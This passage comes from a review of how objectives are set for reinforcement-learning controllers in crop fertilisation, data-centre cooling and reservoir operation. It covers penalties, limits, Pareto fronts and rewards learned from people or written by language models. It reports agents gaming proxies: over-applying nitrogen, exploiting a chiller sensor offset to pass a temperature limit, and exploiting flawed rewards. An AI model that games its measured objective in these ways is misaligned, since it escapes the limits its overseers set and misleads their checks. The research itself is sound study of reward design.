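| Agent trained on the same length | 2,050 | 2,030 | 2,030 |
| Agent trained on one year | 2,050 | 1,930 | 1,740 |
| Pennsylvania fertiliser advice | 1,860 | 1,650 | 1,570 |
| No fertiliser | 740 | 470 | 380 |

The agents beat the local expert advice by 10% over one year and 29% over five, and many of them applied substantially more nitrogen. Turchetta and colleagues attribute the large gains partly to the advice accounting for criteria, such as environmental norms, that the agents' reward left out. Some of the extra profit may therefore come from pollution that the advice was meant to prevent.

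CyclesGym can limit the number of fertiliser applications, total nitrogen, leaching, volatilisation and emissions. However, the published experiments trained every agent without these limits, so they do not show how well the limits work or how much they reduce profit. When the agents fertilised more often than a farmer would, the researchers added a charge of 10 to 50 dollars per hectare for each application instead of limiting the number of applications.

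The experiments support using a longer episode. Profit without fertiliser fell from 740 dollars in a single year to an average of 380 dollars a year over five years, which is consistent with crops depleting the soil's nutrient reserve. Training on a single year did not reward the agent for maintaining that reserve, which probably explains part of its loss over five years. Even without a firm limit, a five-year profit reward accounts for some of the harm to the soil, but it still ignores nitrate that leaves the farm.

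In *WOFOSTGym*, Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern (2025) did train agents under limits, and enforced these with large fixed penalties instead of a multiplier. In one experiment, the reward was yield, with a penalty for using more than 80 kilograms of fertiliser per hectare or 40 centimetres of water in a season. A simple rule that fertilised and irrigated up to these limits stayed within them, but the trained agents earned a higher average reward.

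Wu and colleagues had earlier turned a seasonal nitrogen cap into a penalty in a similar way. Each application beyond their cap incurs a penalty for the whole excess so far, so the agent is penalized again for the first excessive dose when it applies a second.

A firm limit was harder to enforce for potatoes. Solow and colleagues subtracted 10,000 from the reward whenever nutrients ran off the field, which happens when rain or irrigation reaches fertiliser lying on the surface. Agents that could observe both rainfall and surface fertiliser complied better than those that could not, but still caused runoff on some days. A larger penalty might not help much, because applying any fertiliser carries some risk that rain will cause runoff.

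In a third experiment, an agent grew barley under limits of 20 kilograms of fertiliser and 20 centimetres of water. Its yield averaged 4,376 kilograms per hectare over 15 seasons without a violation. It applied 17 kilograms of nitrogen, 6 of phosphorus and 15 of potassium, 38 kilograms in all, so the fertiliser limit must have applied to each nutrient separately. If a designer had meant the limit to cover total fertiliser, the agent would have applied nearly twice the intended maximum.

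Solow and colleagues then trained other networks to imitate this agent, as Tao and colleagues had done with theirs. Direct copying gave a similar yield, 4,598 kilograms, and broke the limits on an average of 0.33 days. Two more elaborate methods yielded less than 3,000 kilograms, and one of them broke the limits on 4.5 days, so a network trained to imitate a policy that obeys the limits may not obey them itself.

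### Google's data centres

Cooling systems provide evidence from outside simulation. In 2016 DeepMind reported on a system that recommended settings to the operators of a Google data centre. Some of its neural networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would stay within the operating limits. The system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

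PUE is an imperfect proxy. If the computers use 100 units of energy and everything else uses 12, PUE is 1.12. Suppose warmer air makes the fans inside the servers work harder, so that the computers use 104 units and everything else uses 10. PUE improves to 1.10, but total consumption rises from 112 to 114. A temperature limit restricts how far a system can lower PUE in this way.

Operators liked the results but found carrying out the recommendations by hand too much work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the successor, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it searched for the actions with the lowest predicted energy use that met the operators' limits. The data centre's local controller then checked the chosen actions against its own limits. Operators could take over at any time, and the cooling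 reverted to the old rules if the system broke a limit.

With Google's system, energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below the historical baseline at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. Google had narrowed the system's operating range for safety, which reduced the savings. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Gao says the agent operated under the existing limits on temperature, pump speeds and how quickly chillers could switch on and off, so he calls the savings "pure gain".

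These figures come from the companies that built the systems. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the 40% claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says the claim is still the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be weak evidence of what another operator can achieve.

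### Two commercial cooling plants

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a later trial in much more detail in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted the Google algorithm to a university campus and to a complex with shops, flats and a clinic.

The reward was minus the energy the chiller plant used in each five-minute step. The other requirements were set as 59 limits on the agent's actions and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. The researchers had considered penalizing violations of the sensor limits instead, since small ones were acceptable, but found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values".

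They used no multiplier either. At each step the program generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met the action limits. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with the sensor readings that were subject to limits. The program discarded any combination whose predicted reading came too close to a limit, using a wider margin where the networks disagreed more. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use.

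For three months at each site, the agent and the existing controller ran on alternate days. The agent used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, after adjusting for weather and cooling demand. It met the sensor limits about as often as the existing controller. Engineers had tuned that controller before the trial, which made it a stronger baseline than usual.

The researchers had to correct the limits repeatedly. Facility managers could easily recognise unacceptable situations, but they had never had to list them all in advance. One temperature limit depended on six other measurements and settings. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action, so the old controller took over. Some limits prohibited things that the old controller regularly did. Engineers from Trane, which supplied the building controls, helped the researchers find and relax these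 limits.

The researchers also had to set the number of running chillers with a hand-written rule and leave only the other settings to the agent. To protect the equipment, chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, but the agent predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

More recent work favours blocking bad actions over penalising them. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a system that corrected unsafe actions after the agent proposed them. This led to far fewer temperature violations than adding penalties to the reward, and still saved substantial power. The review also finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* reports savings of 14 to 21% from one of the newer deployments, in a production data centre.

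### Harms outside the list

Limits cover only what the designers thought to include. The reward of Luo and colleagues counts the energy used by the chiller plant but not by the fans that blow air through the building, which may use more if the plant supplies warmer water. It also leaves out the water that cooling towers evaporate. In Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), the agent sets the airflow within fixed bounds on temperature and humidity. Airflow largely determines both fan energy and water use in those data centers, so reducing one can reduce the other, but a plant that cools by evaporation may have to use more of one to save the other.

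Advocates of limits can answer that a reward with penalties for harm has the same gaps, and that a limit on actions can prevent harms nobody foresaw. Any reasonable cap on fertiliser would have stopped the agent that Tao and colleagues trained with free nitrogen from over-applying it, even in Zaragoza, where a leaching penalty would have had no effect. Operators of a cooling plant can also add a limit after seeing a problem and return control to the old system in the meantime, but a farmer who discovers an omission after the nitrogen is in the soil has no such fallback.

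### At the edge of a limit

An agent with a narrow reward operates as close to its limits as it can, so errors in the limit or the sensor matter. Luo and colleagues' agent tried to supply water as warm as the limit of 45°F (7.2°C) allowed. The temperature sensor in one chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor that determined compliance, and the agent learned to set that chiller to 47°F to get a compliant reading of 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, since the old controller had been cooling the water more than necessary. But if the compliance sensor had drifted low instead, the same behaviour would have broken the real limit without anyone noticing. Designers can reduce this risk with a safety margin, though this also reduces the savings.

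A limit also gives the agent no reason to do better than required. In the invented field, the agent leaches 31 kilograms, so a limit of 35 has no effect. The agent could prevent another kilogram of leaching by giving up less than one kilogram of grain, but its reward doesn't include that benefit. Adding a penalty of 12 kilograms of grain per kilogram leached would reduce leaching to 24. Designers can therefore combine a modest penalty, which encourages reductions that give up little grain, with a limit that still caps leaching if the penalty is too low.

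### Limits on averages and outcomes

The standard constrained problem limits an average, which is too weak for equipment that one hot afternoon can destroy. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) argues that cooling limits must hold at every moment of every episode, including early training, when the agent is still exploring. It proposes using an established rule-based controller as a safe reference for the learned policy.

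How firm a limit can be depends on what it restricts. Luo and colleagues could guarantee the limits on actions because the program never proposed a forbidden setting, but the limits on sensor readings held only if the predictions were right. Similarly, a farming agent can always obey a cap on fertiliser, but whether it stays under a cap on leaching depends on rain that falls after it has acted.

Limits that combine several quantities are even harder to enforce. Baja and colleagues' limits on nitrogen use efficiency and nitrogen surplus failed to constrain their agents. If no available policy meets a limit, the multiplier keeps rising until the penalty outweighs the reward. Capping only the fertiliser avoids this problem but controls pollution only roughly. In Wu and colleagues' Florida simulations, a cap of 80 kilograms would have allowed both the agent's well-timed doses and a single early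 dose that leached about twice as much.

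## The view that objectives should be kept apart and people should choose

With prices, target ranges and limits, a designer must decide before training how much of one good to give up for another. Some researchers would instead train many policies that make different trade-offs, measure the results of each, and then let the people affected, or their government, pick one.

Hydroelectric dams are the best-developed example. A dam generates more electricity from the same water when its reservoir is full, because the water falls further. But a full reservoir has no room to catch a flood. Farmers downstream need much of their water at planting time, regardless of electricity demand, and fish and wetlands depend on river flows that the dam alters. An agent rewarded only for electricity would keep the reservoir high without accounting for flood control, farming or wildlife.

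### The case for choosing after training

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers usually handle such a dam. They give the agent a large penalty for a flood, a reward for power, and a penalty whenever irrigation falls short. They train it, look at the policy, change the numbers and repeat until the behaviour seems acceptable.

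This process stops at the first acceptable policy, so nobody learns whether a much better one exists. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a wet clutch, which must engage quickly and smoothly. One team combined the two aims in a single reward and got acceptable results. A later study tried several ways of combining them and found better policies.

A more serious objection is that an engineer who sets the flood penalty is deciding how much flood risk a city should accept in return for electricity, which is a government's decision. The engineer is also guessing, because doubling the reward for power does not double the power. Residents could tell how often their street will flood from a table that lists the flood levels, power output and irrigation shortfalls of thirty policies, but not from a penalty of 1,000 points.

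Separate objectives also make mistakes easier to diagnose. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase. With a single reward, its owner can learn only that swerving would have lowered the expected score by 3.451 points. Separate estimates might show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the risk of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then check whether the estimate was wrong or the robot gave too much weight to avoiding the dog. If priorities change, the owner can switch to another policy from the set without retraining.

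### Pareto fronts

Suppose an invented dam has four possible operating policies:

| Policy | Power (GWh a year) | Irrigation (million m³ a year) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 |
| B | 55 | 55 |
| C | 20 | 100 |
| D | 50 | 50 |

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates D, so nobody who cares only about power and irrigation would choose D. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no available policy dominates it. A, B and C are Pareto-optimal, and their results form the *Pareto front*. Moving along the front improves one objective only by giving up some of another.

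Crop agents still usually train on a single weighted sum of objectives, as in *CROPS* (2024), whose reward has four adjustable weights. But anyone can check which trained policies are Pareto-optimal. Of the six Florida maize policies that Tao and colleagues compared, only the profit policy and the one trained with a doubled nitrogen price are Pareto-optimal for profit and leaching.

Now suppose the dam's designer trains an agent on a weighted sum, in which each million cubic metres of irrigation water is worth k GWh of power:

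score = power + k × irrigation

A scores 100 + 20k, B scores 55 + 55k and C scores 20 + 100k. A beats B when k is below 1.29, and C beats B when k is above 0.78. Together these ranges cover every value of k, so B never has the highest score. Yet farmers and the power company might well settle on B, which gives each of them more than half of their best result. An agent can be made to choose B with a firm limit, by having it maximise power while supplying at least 50 million cubic metres.

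This result changes if the operator can choose at random. Using A in half of all years and C in the rest gives an average of 60 GWh and 60 million cubic metres, which is better than B on both counts. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that, in general, weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may be random. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that, for any preference that improves with each objective, the best policy mixes no more fixed policies than there are objectives.

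Both results concern averages. Under the random policy, farmers get 20 million cubic metres in half of all years, and an orchard that dies in one of those years can't benefit from water in later years. Hayes and colleagues therefore advise designers to ask early whether people care about the average result or about each outcome separately, and whether they would accept a random policy. Patients, for instance, would probably object to a random choice of medicine.

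### How multi-objective agents learn

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a list of rewards at each step, one for each objective. For a dam, the list might contain the month's power output, with the irrigation shortfall and flood damage as negative numbers. The return is also a list. One policy's return is often better than another's on some objectives and worse on others, so the training program has to find a set of policies instead of a single best one.

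The simplest method is to train one agent on a weighted sum of the objectives, record its result on each, and repeat with other weights. The program then discards every policy that another one dominates. This takes many training runs and misses compromises like B.

Pianosi, Castelletti and Restelli (2013), in *Tree-based fitted Q-iteration*, reduced the number of runs to one by making the weights an input to the function the agent learns. Their companion study, *A multiobjective reinforcement learning approach to water resources systems operation*, tested the method on the Hoa Binh reservoir in Vietnam, where it was about as accurate as separate runs. It also beat a method that tunes a release rule of fixed shape, except when engineers already knew a good shape.

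*C-MORL* (2024) first trains a few policies, each with fixed weights on the objectives. It then finds the sparsest parts of the Pareto front and fills them by improving one objective while keeping the others above set levels.

Other methods improve a whole population of policies at once. Hayes and colleagues tested one of these on a simulated dam that had to meet water demand without flooding the land upstream. In each of 30 rounds, the program sampled 50 policies and ran each ten times. It favoured policies that no other dominated and whose results lay far from their neighbours'. By the last round, 48 of the 50 were on or near the front. For comparison, the researchers trained 30 separate agents on randomly weighted sums of the two objectives. This took 30 times as much simulation, and most of the agents ended up with nearly the same result as one another. This may be partly because the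 random weights did not correct for the objectives' different scales.

Hayes and colleagues recommend testing every policy again in fresh simulations before anyone chooses among them. The estimates that an agent learns during training contain errors, so people who pick the best-looking policy from a long list are likely to pick one whose performance was overestimated.

### Whether a single reward is enough

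In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and all its abilities can arise from maximising a reward in a rich enough environment. In their example, an agent earns one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and even build a company. They consider a single number at each step enough to represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a special case that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward would also solve.

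In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) answer that Silver and colleagues have this backwards. A single reward is a list with one entry, so methods for lists also work for single rewards, but not vice versa. They point out that weighted sums miss compromises like B and cannot express some preferences, such as strict priority for one objective. They also find the pebble collector alarming, because an agent that pursues one quantity without restraint may sacrifice everything else.

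Vamplew and colleagues want developers to expect mistakes. Under their proposal, an agent learns policies for many possible preferences, an overseer selects one policy, and people review the outcome after an incident or at regular intervals. The reviewers can then switch policies, retrain the agent where its estimates were poor, or add an objective nobody had thought of.

The two groups are partly arguing about different claims. Silver and colleagues claim that pursuing almost any one goal in a complex world produces intelligence. They say in a footnote that they are not defending the *reward hypothesis*, the older idea that rewards can represent every goal. Their claim could be true even if no single reward captured what people want from a dam.

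Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a result that supports Vamplew and colleagues on what a reward can represent. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can rank all policies in the same order as a multi-objective rule only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, this excludes strict priorities, minimum thresholds, and rules that judge a policy by its worst objective. The proof concerns the whole ranking because training rarely finds the best policy. If only the best policy matters, then for any fixed policy that depends only on the current state, some reward of this kind makes it optimal.

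Silver and colleagues define rewards more loosely, allowing them to depend on everything that has happened so far. The dam's designer could therefore wait until the end of the year and reward the agent with the lower of its two totals, counting a GWh and a million cubic metres as one point each. A and C would receive 20, B would receive 55, and the agent would choose B. The nitrogen-efficiency reward of Baja and colleagues is similarly calculated from the season's totals at harvest. But no single reward can favour the random mixture of A and C over both of them, because the mixture's expected reward lies between theirs.

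The mathematical case against weighted sums is therefore strong, but it is weaker against single rewards in general. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) states the exact conditions a person's goals must meet for a single reward to represent them. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) applies multi-objective ideas to problems with one reward, for example to make agents more cautious about risk. The argument about who should decide is unaffected, because a designer who rewards the lower of two totals has already chosen B for everyone.

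### Four descriptions of the Red River

Even when objectives are kept apart, someone must still decide how to measure each one. Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *Rival framings*, using the Red River in Vietnam, where four large reservoirs generate power, supply farms and protect Hanoi, whose dikes are 13.4 metres high, from floods.

The researchers used evolutionary multi-objective direct policy search, a close relative of reinforcement learning. A policy is a formula with 176 adjustable numbers that uses the four storage levels, the inflow and the date to set each day's releases. The program simulates many such formulas on artificial river flows, keeps those that no other formula dominates, and recombines and varies them to make new ones. According to Quinn and colleagues, earlier work with this method found policies for Hoa Binh that beat its historical operation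 on every objective. When such policies exist, everyone can gain without first agreeing on how to weight the objectives.

They ran the search with four different sets of objectives:

| Version | Power and irrigation | Floods |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Worst of 50 twenty-year averages | Worst of 50 twenty-year averages of estimated damage |
| Worst 1% | Level that only 1 year in 100 falls short of | Peak level at Hanoi in a 1-in-100-year flood; time above 6 metres |
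| Expected value | Average year | Same peak level; average time above 6 metres |
| Expected value, steady power | As above, plus year-to-year variation in power | As above |

Several policies from the worst-case version let a 1-in-100-year flood overtop the dikes, although this version was meant to be the most cautious. Vietnam's agriculture ministry had wanted conservative policies, and its flood committee had suggested the damage formula, which rises very steeply once the river passes 11.25 metres. Policies from this version did well on power by every measure, so the harsh flood penalty had in effect favoured hydropower.

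Averaging caused the problem, because it could hide one disastrous year among 19 dry ones and count many small floods as equal to one catastrophe. The steep formula also made the scores depend so heavily on a few extreme days that the ranking of policies changed when Quinn and colleagues tested them on 100 times as many simulated flows. Replacing the formula with the peak water level in a 1-in-100-year flood, and requiring that level to stay below the top of the dikes, produced policies that also protected the city in the new simulations.

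A compromise policy from the worst-case version stores nearly all the early monsoon rain in the largest reservoirs, which keeps the river at Hanoi low at first. Once those reservoirs are full, they have to spill, and the river rises quickly while smaller reservoirs still have room. A compromise policy from the worst-1% version releases water as the reservoirs fill. The river then overtops the dikes only when all the storage is in use, which happens less often, but policies from this version generate less power in an average year.

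The study also found a conflict within flood protection. The policy with the lowest extreme floods keeps the river moderately high for much of the monsoon, so the river passes 6 metres more often and presses on the dikes for longer. A single "flood safety" objective would have hidden this choice.

Changing some objectives can affect how well policies perform on an objective that stays the same. The expected-value version used the same peak-flood measure as the worst-1% version, but its policies did worse on that measure when the researchers tested them on new river flows. The policies had overfit to the flows used in the search.

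### Newer reservoir studies

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025) compared three multi-objective learning algorithms with the search method from the Red River study. Their simulation covers four dams on the Nile over 240 months. Its objectives are irrigation in Egypt, irrigation in Sudan, the water level at Egypt's High Aswan Dam, and power from Ethiopia's Grand Renaissance Dam.

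They scored each set of policies by its *hypervolume*, which measures the range of outcomes that at least one policy in the set equals or beats. The best learning algorithm reached 68% of the search method's hypervolume, and the others reached 10% and 1%. The search method found 327 policies, compared with 41 for the best learning algorithm.

The comparison may favor the search method, which used more simulation. The learning algorithms trained for 200,000 simulated months, or about 830 runs of 20 years, while the search evaluated 20,000 policies, each on at least one full run. But Osika and colleagues chose these amounts because results had stopped improving, so more training might not have helped. Hypervolume is also a poor measure of usefulness. In Hayes and colleagues' dam test, one round of training almost doubled the expected benefit to users but raised hypervolume by only 30%.

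*MARLIN* (2025) adds ecology to safety, supply and efficiency as goals for a network of reservoirs, and specifies a minimum flow for the river. Its safety score counts the times a reservoir rises above its safe level and multiplies each by a weight that gives priority to populated areas. Even with safety listed separately, the score contains a hidden judgement, because the weight determines whose land is more likely to flood. Zanutto, Ficchì and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning of multi-timescale forecast information for designing operating policies*, address what a reservoir policy should observe. They found that, with the forecasts now available, accurate short-range ones were more useful than longer-range ones that would ideally carry more information.

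### Too many policies to compare

Pareto fronts become hard to compute and interpret as the number of objectives grows. If a designer tries every combination of weights in steps of a tenth, two objectives require 11 training runs, four require 286 and six require 3,003. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) calls such an exhaustive search impractical. Large fronts are also hard to review, and few ministers would read through all 327 policies for the Nile.

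Supporters reply that people need not compare every policy. Quinn and colleagues thinned each front to about 100 policies for display, and describe software that lets people hide any policy that fails their minimum standards. For each of two versions, Quinn and colleagues then examined three policies in detail: the best for power, the best for floods and a compromise. In another approach, people choose between pairs of outcomes, and their preferences are estimated from their choices. Hayes and colleagues cite a traffic study that did this with 11 objectives.

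These methods are only as good as the measures they use. Officials who saw only the worst-case front for the Red River could have chosen a compromise that looked sensible but left Hanoi exposed to a major flood.

### Objectives that nobody listed

A front covers only the listed objectives, so the sorting can discard policies that serve others. In the invented dam example, D provides less power and irrigation than B. If that is because D leaves more water in the river during the dry season, it may be the best policy for fish, but the program would delete it before anyone who cares about fish saw the list. The Red River study had no ecological objective, and Quinn and colleagues left ecological effects to later work.

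Supporters can answer that a varied set of policies makes an omission easier to repair. Once someone mentions fish, analysts can measure every stored policy on dry-season flow, just as Quinn and colleagues scored the policies from each version on the objectives of the others. One of the policies may be acceptable, especially if the analysts also kept the dominated ones. If none is, the agent has to learn again, and Hayes and colleagues list adding objectives without discarding earlier learning as an open problem.

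### Who chooses

Someone still has to choose among the policies on a front. For a reservoir within one country, Hayes and colleagues suggest that a local council or government decide after seeing the options. No single authority can decide for the Nile. Ethiopia wants electricity from its new dam, Egypt fears for its water supply, and Osika and colleagues describe the negotiations as stalled. A front could show the three countries how much irrigation Egypt would lose for a given amount of Ethiopian power. It could also rule out any plan that leaves one of them worse off on the listed objectives without benefiting another. The countries would still have to bargain over the remaining plans, and each would have a reason to dispute the list of objectives and how the analysts measured them.

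## The view that the objective should be learned from people or stated in words

Prices, target ranges, limits and Pareto fronts depend on someone writing down the right measures. Some researchers argue that people specify objectives too poorly for an agent to take them literally. They propose that the agent treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, or learn the objective from people's actions, judgements or ordinary language.

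### How well experts write rewards

Designers make mistakes even when they have only four reward values to choose. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to be fed for as many steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants set a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

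A simple reward would have been correct: 1 point for every step on which the agent is fed, and nothing otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added rewards for other things, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed in at least one layout of the grid. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

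One participant gave the agent 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. But the agent maximises its total reward, and it can collect 0.3 at every step by staying at the water and drinking. Walking to the food risks thirst on the way, so the best policy under this reward is to drink forever. Most participants (83%) ranked situations by how good they seemed, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. A fertiliser reward with a daily bonus for ample soil nitrogen would have the same flaw.

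In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward by trial and error. This can fit the reward to one training set-up. When the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by the results they produced, the ranking with a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking with 0.8. Energy researchers also tune rewards by hand. *AutoGrid AI* (2025) describes manually adjusting a microgrid agent's reward, and *Building2Building* (2026) warns that weights for comfort and energy often need retuning for each building.

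Published rewards can fail much simpler tests. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and examined ten closely. For nine of these, they could calculate the score of a drive that ends in a crash halfway and the score of a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher score. Even the most cautious reward favoured driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes matter less.)

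A lenient crash penalty is useful because a harsh one can teach an unskilled agent never to move, much as some fertiliser agents learned to apply nothing. Knox and colleagues suggest starting training from a competent policy, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its proper level.

Their test needs only two outcomes that people can easily rank, and it requires no training. It would have flagged the free-nitrogen reward of Tao and colleagues, which gave a slightly higher score to applying 19,920 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare than to applying 200.

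### The written reward as evidence

Designers usually check a reward under particular conditions and stop adjusting it when the behaviour looks right. The finished reward is therefore good evidence of what they want under those conditions but weak evidence of what they want under others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a method.

Suppose that the score of a season is w·φ, where φ lists quantities such as grain, fertiliser and leaching, and w lists their weights. The designer writes the weights w̃, which may differ from the true weights w\*. The agent assumes that designers tend to write weights that lead to good results in the training environment, as judged by the true weights:

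P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average of the quantities that result from training on w̃, and β expresses how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights:

P(w\* | w̃) ∝ P(w\*) × exp(β w\*·φ̃) / Z(w\*)

P(w\*) is the probability of those weights before the agent saw the reward. Z(w\*) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so the fraction compares the designer's choice with the alternatives.

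In a farm version of this problem, suppose a designer tests a reward of yield minus 5 kilograms of grain per kilogram of fertiliser on a clay field. The field has the yield curve used earlier, but no nitrate leaches at any dose. The agent applies 175 kilograms, and the designer is satisfied. The true objective might also include a penalty of 0, 25, 50 or 100 kilograms of grain per kilogram of nitrate leached. On clay, a given dose scores the same under all four penalties, so the agent cannot infer from the designer's reward which one is right.

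The agent then moves to a sandy field, where leaching follows the earlier formula of 0.001N². If it takes the reward literally, it again applies 175 kilograms, and 31 kilograms leach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent choose the plan that does best under the least favourable of the plausible objectives. Here the least favourable objective has a charge of 100, so the agent applies 88 kilograms, and about 8 kilograms leach. The cautious plan reduces the harvest by 12%.

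If the designer had tested the reward on sand, the agent could infer much more. Under a charge of 100, the dose of 175 scores 6,000 and the best dose scores 7,531. A designer who thought 100 was the right charge would probably have noticed the leaching and written a different reward, so the agent could treat a charge of 100 as unlikely and fertilise more freely.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on simulated maps. The designer's reward covered grass, dirt and a target, but the test maps also contained lava. A robot using the method entered the lava far less often than one that optimized the reward as written, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. The method worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into one of the familiar terrains.

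Booth and colleagues' results support the method's main assumption, since many of their experts wrote rewards that worked in some layouts and failed in others. But the method needs a list of possible objectives, and the list determines how cautious the agent is. If the largest charge in the farm example were 500 instead of 100, the dose would fall to 29 kilograms. The agent also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a new fertiliser that barely leaches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect agents will need to ask the designer questions.

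Later work makes the designer's task easier. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people write a separate reward for each environment, and the program infers a common objective from all of them. In farming, this could mean one reward for clay and one for sand. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for situations where the current reward may fail and shows them to the designer. In tests with simulated designers, this led to better driving rewards than the original proxy. Situations that exposed flaws could look easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars.

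### Learning from what people do and prefer

An agent can also learn without a written reward. In imitation learning, it copies the actions an expert took in each situation. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a reward under which the expert's actions would be close to the best available, and the agent then trains on that reward. If the inferred reward is right, the agent can handle situations the expert never met.

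Growers and plant operators could supply such demonstrations, often from records they already keep. *Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control* (2025) recommends learning from growers in this way. Logs from the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a competition run from Wageningen, are available, and *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* (2026) used them to check the terms of a hand-written reward. In the crop simulators, Tao and colleagues and Solow and colleagues used demonstrations from other trained agents, so their results are weak evidence about learning from farmers.

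Farmers' records are a seriously flawed guide to the true objective because farmers often apply extra nitrogen as insurance and rarely pay for what leaches. An agent that assumes their choices are nearly optimal will infer that clean groundwater is worth very little. The records also leave out the wishes of people who drink the water but don't farm.

Comparisons can include them. A program shows people two simulated seasons and asks which they prefer, then fits a reward R so that the probability of preferring season A to season B is

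1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

In the invented field, lowering the dose from 175 kilograms to 117 reduces the harvest by 632 kilograms of grain and prevents 17 kilograms of leaching. If a resident prefers the smaller dose, and fertiliser costs 5 kilograms of grain per kilogram, the resident must value each kilogram of leaching prevented at 20 kilograms of grain or more. Further comparisons narrow the range. Farmers, residents and a water company could make these comparisons, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give each group's answers.

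Control-room operators could compare two days of temperatures and energy use. This would have suited Luo and colleagues' facility managers, who found problems easier to recognise than to list. People's comparisons can also be used to test an existing reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward agrees with those comparisons, and warns that the measure is misleading if people's stated preferences don't match what they believe.

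### Rewards written by language models

*Energy Vision–Language–Action* (2026) notes that residents describe goals such as lower bills, comfort or less wear on the battery, rather than thinking about their heating in numerical weights. Its benchmark keeps a home's conditions fixed and changes only the stated goal, to test whether the predicted battery schedule changes as well.

Another approach is to have a language model translate the goal into a reward formula. For a network of low-flying aircraft, the model in *Large Language Model-enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Low-Altitude Economy Networking* (2025) wrote a weighted sum of energy use and position, multiplied by a penalty. *OccuReward* (2026) applies the idea to buildings and examines whether the resulting rewards keep some groups of occupants less comfortable than others. The language model revises its reward using a numerical index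 of how equally comfort is distributed, which the designers still had to define. According to one summary, this made comfort considerably more equal and maintained energy efficiency.

Much of this work automates trial and error. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical process in which a language model writes a reward, receives the training results and writes another. In general control tasks, *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found that the average candidate failed, so users need many attempts to get a good one. Its system uses the same task description to produce both the rewards and the performance measures that select the best candidate, so if the model misinterprets the description, the same mistake can affect both.

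A language model can also control equipment directly. *Office in the loop* reports a trial in a real office where generative AI chose the temperature settings. The largest energy saving was 48%, and the largest improvement in comfort was 26%.

### Crop policies that read their objective

Gui and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this idea in farming. Their AgriManager framework uses a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as the policy. Every ten days in the growing season, the model receives a prompt with its objective, the state of the crop and soil, and the available actions. It then chooses a dose of fertiliser or water, or does nothing. They train the model with reinforcement learning. One version writes brief reasoning before each action, and the other gives only the action.

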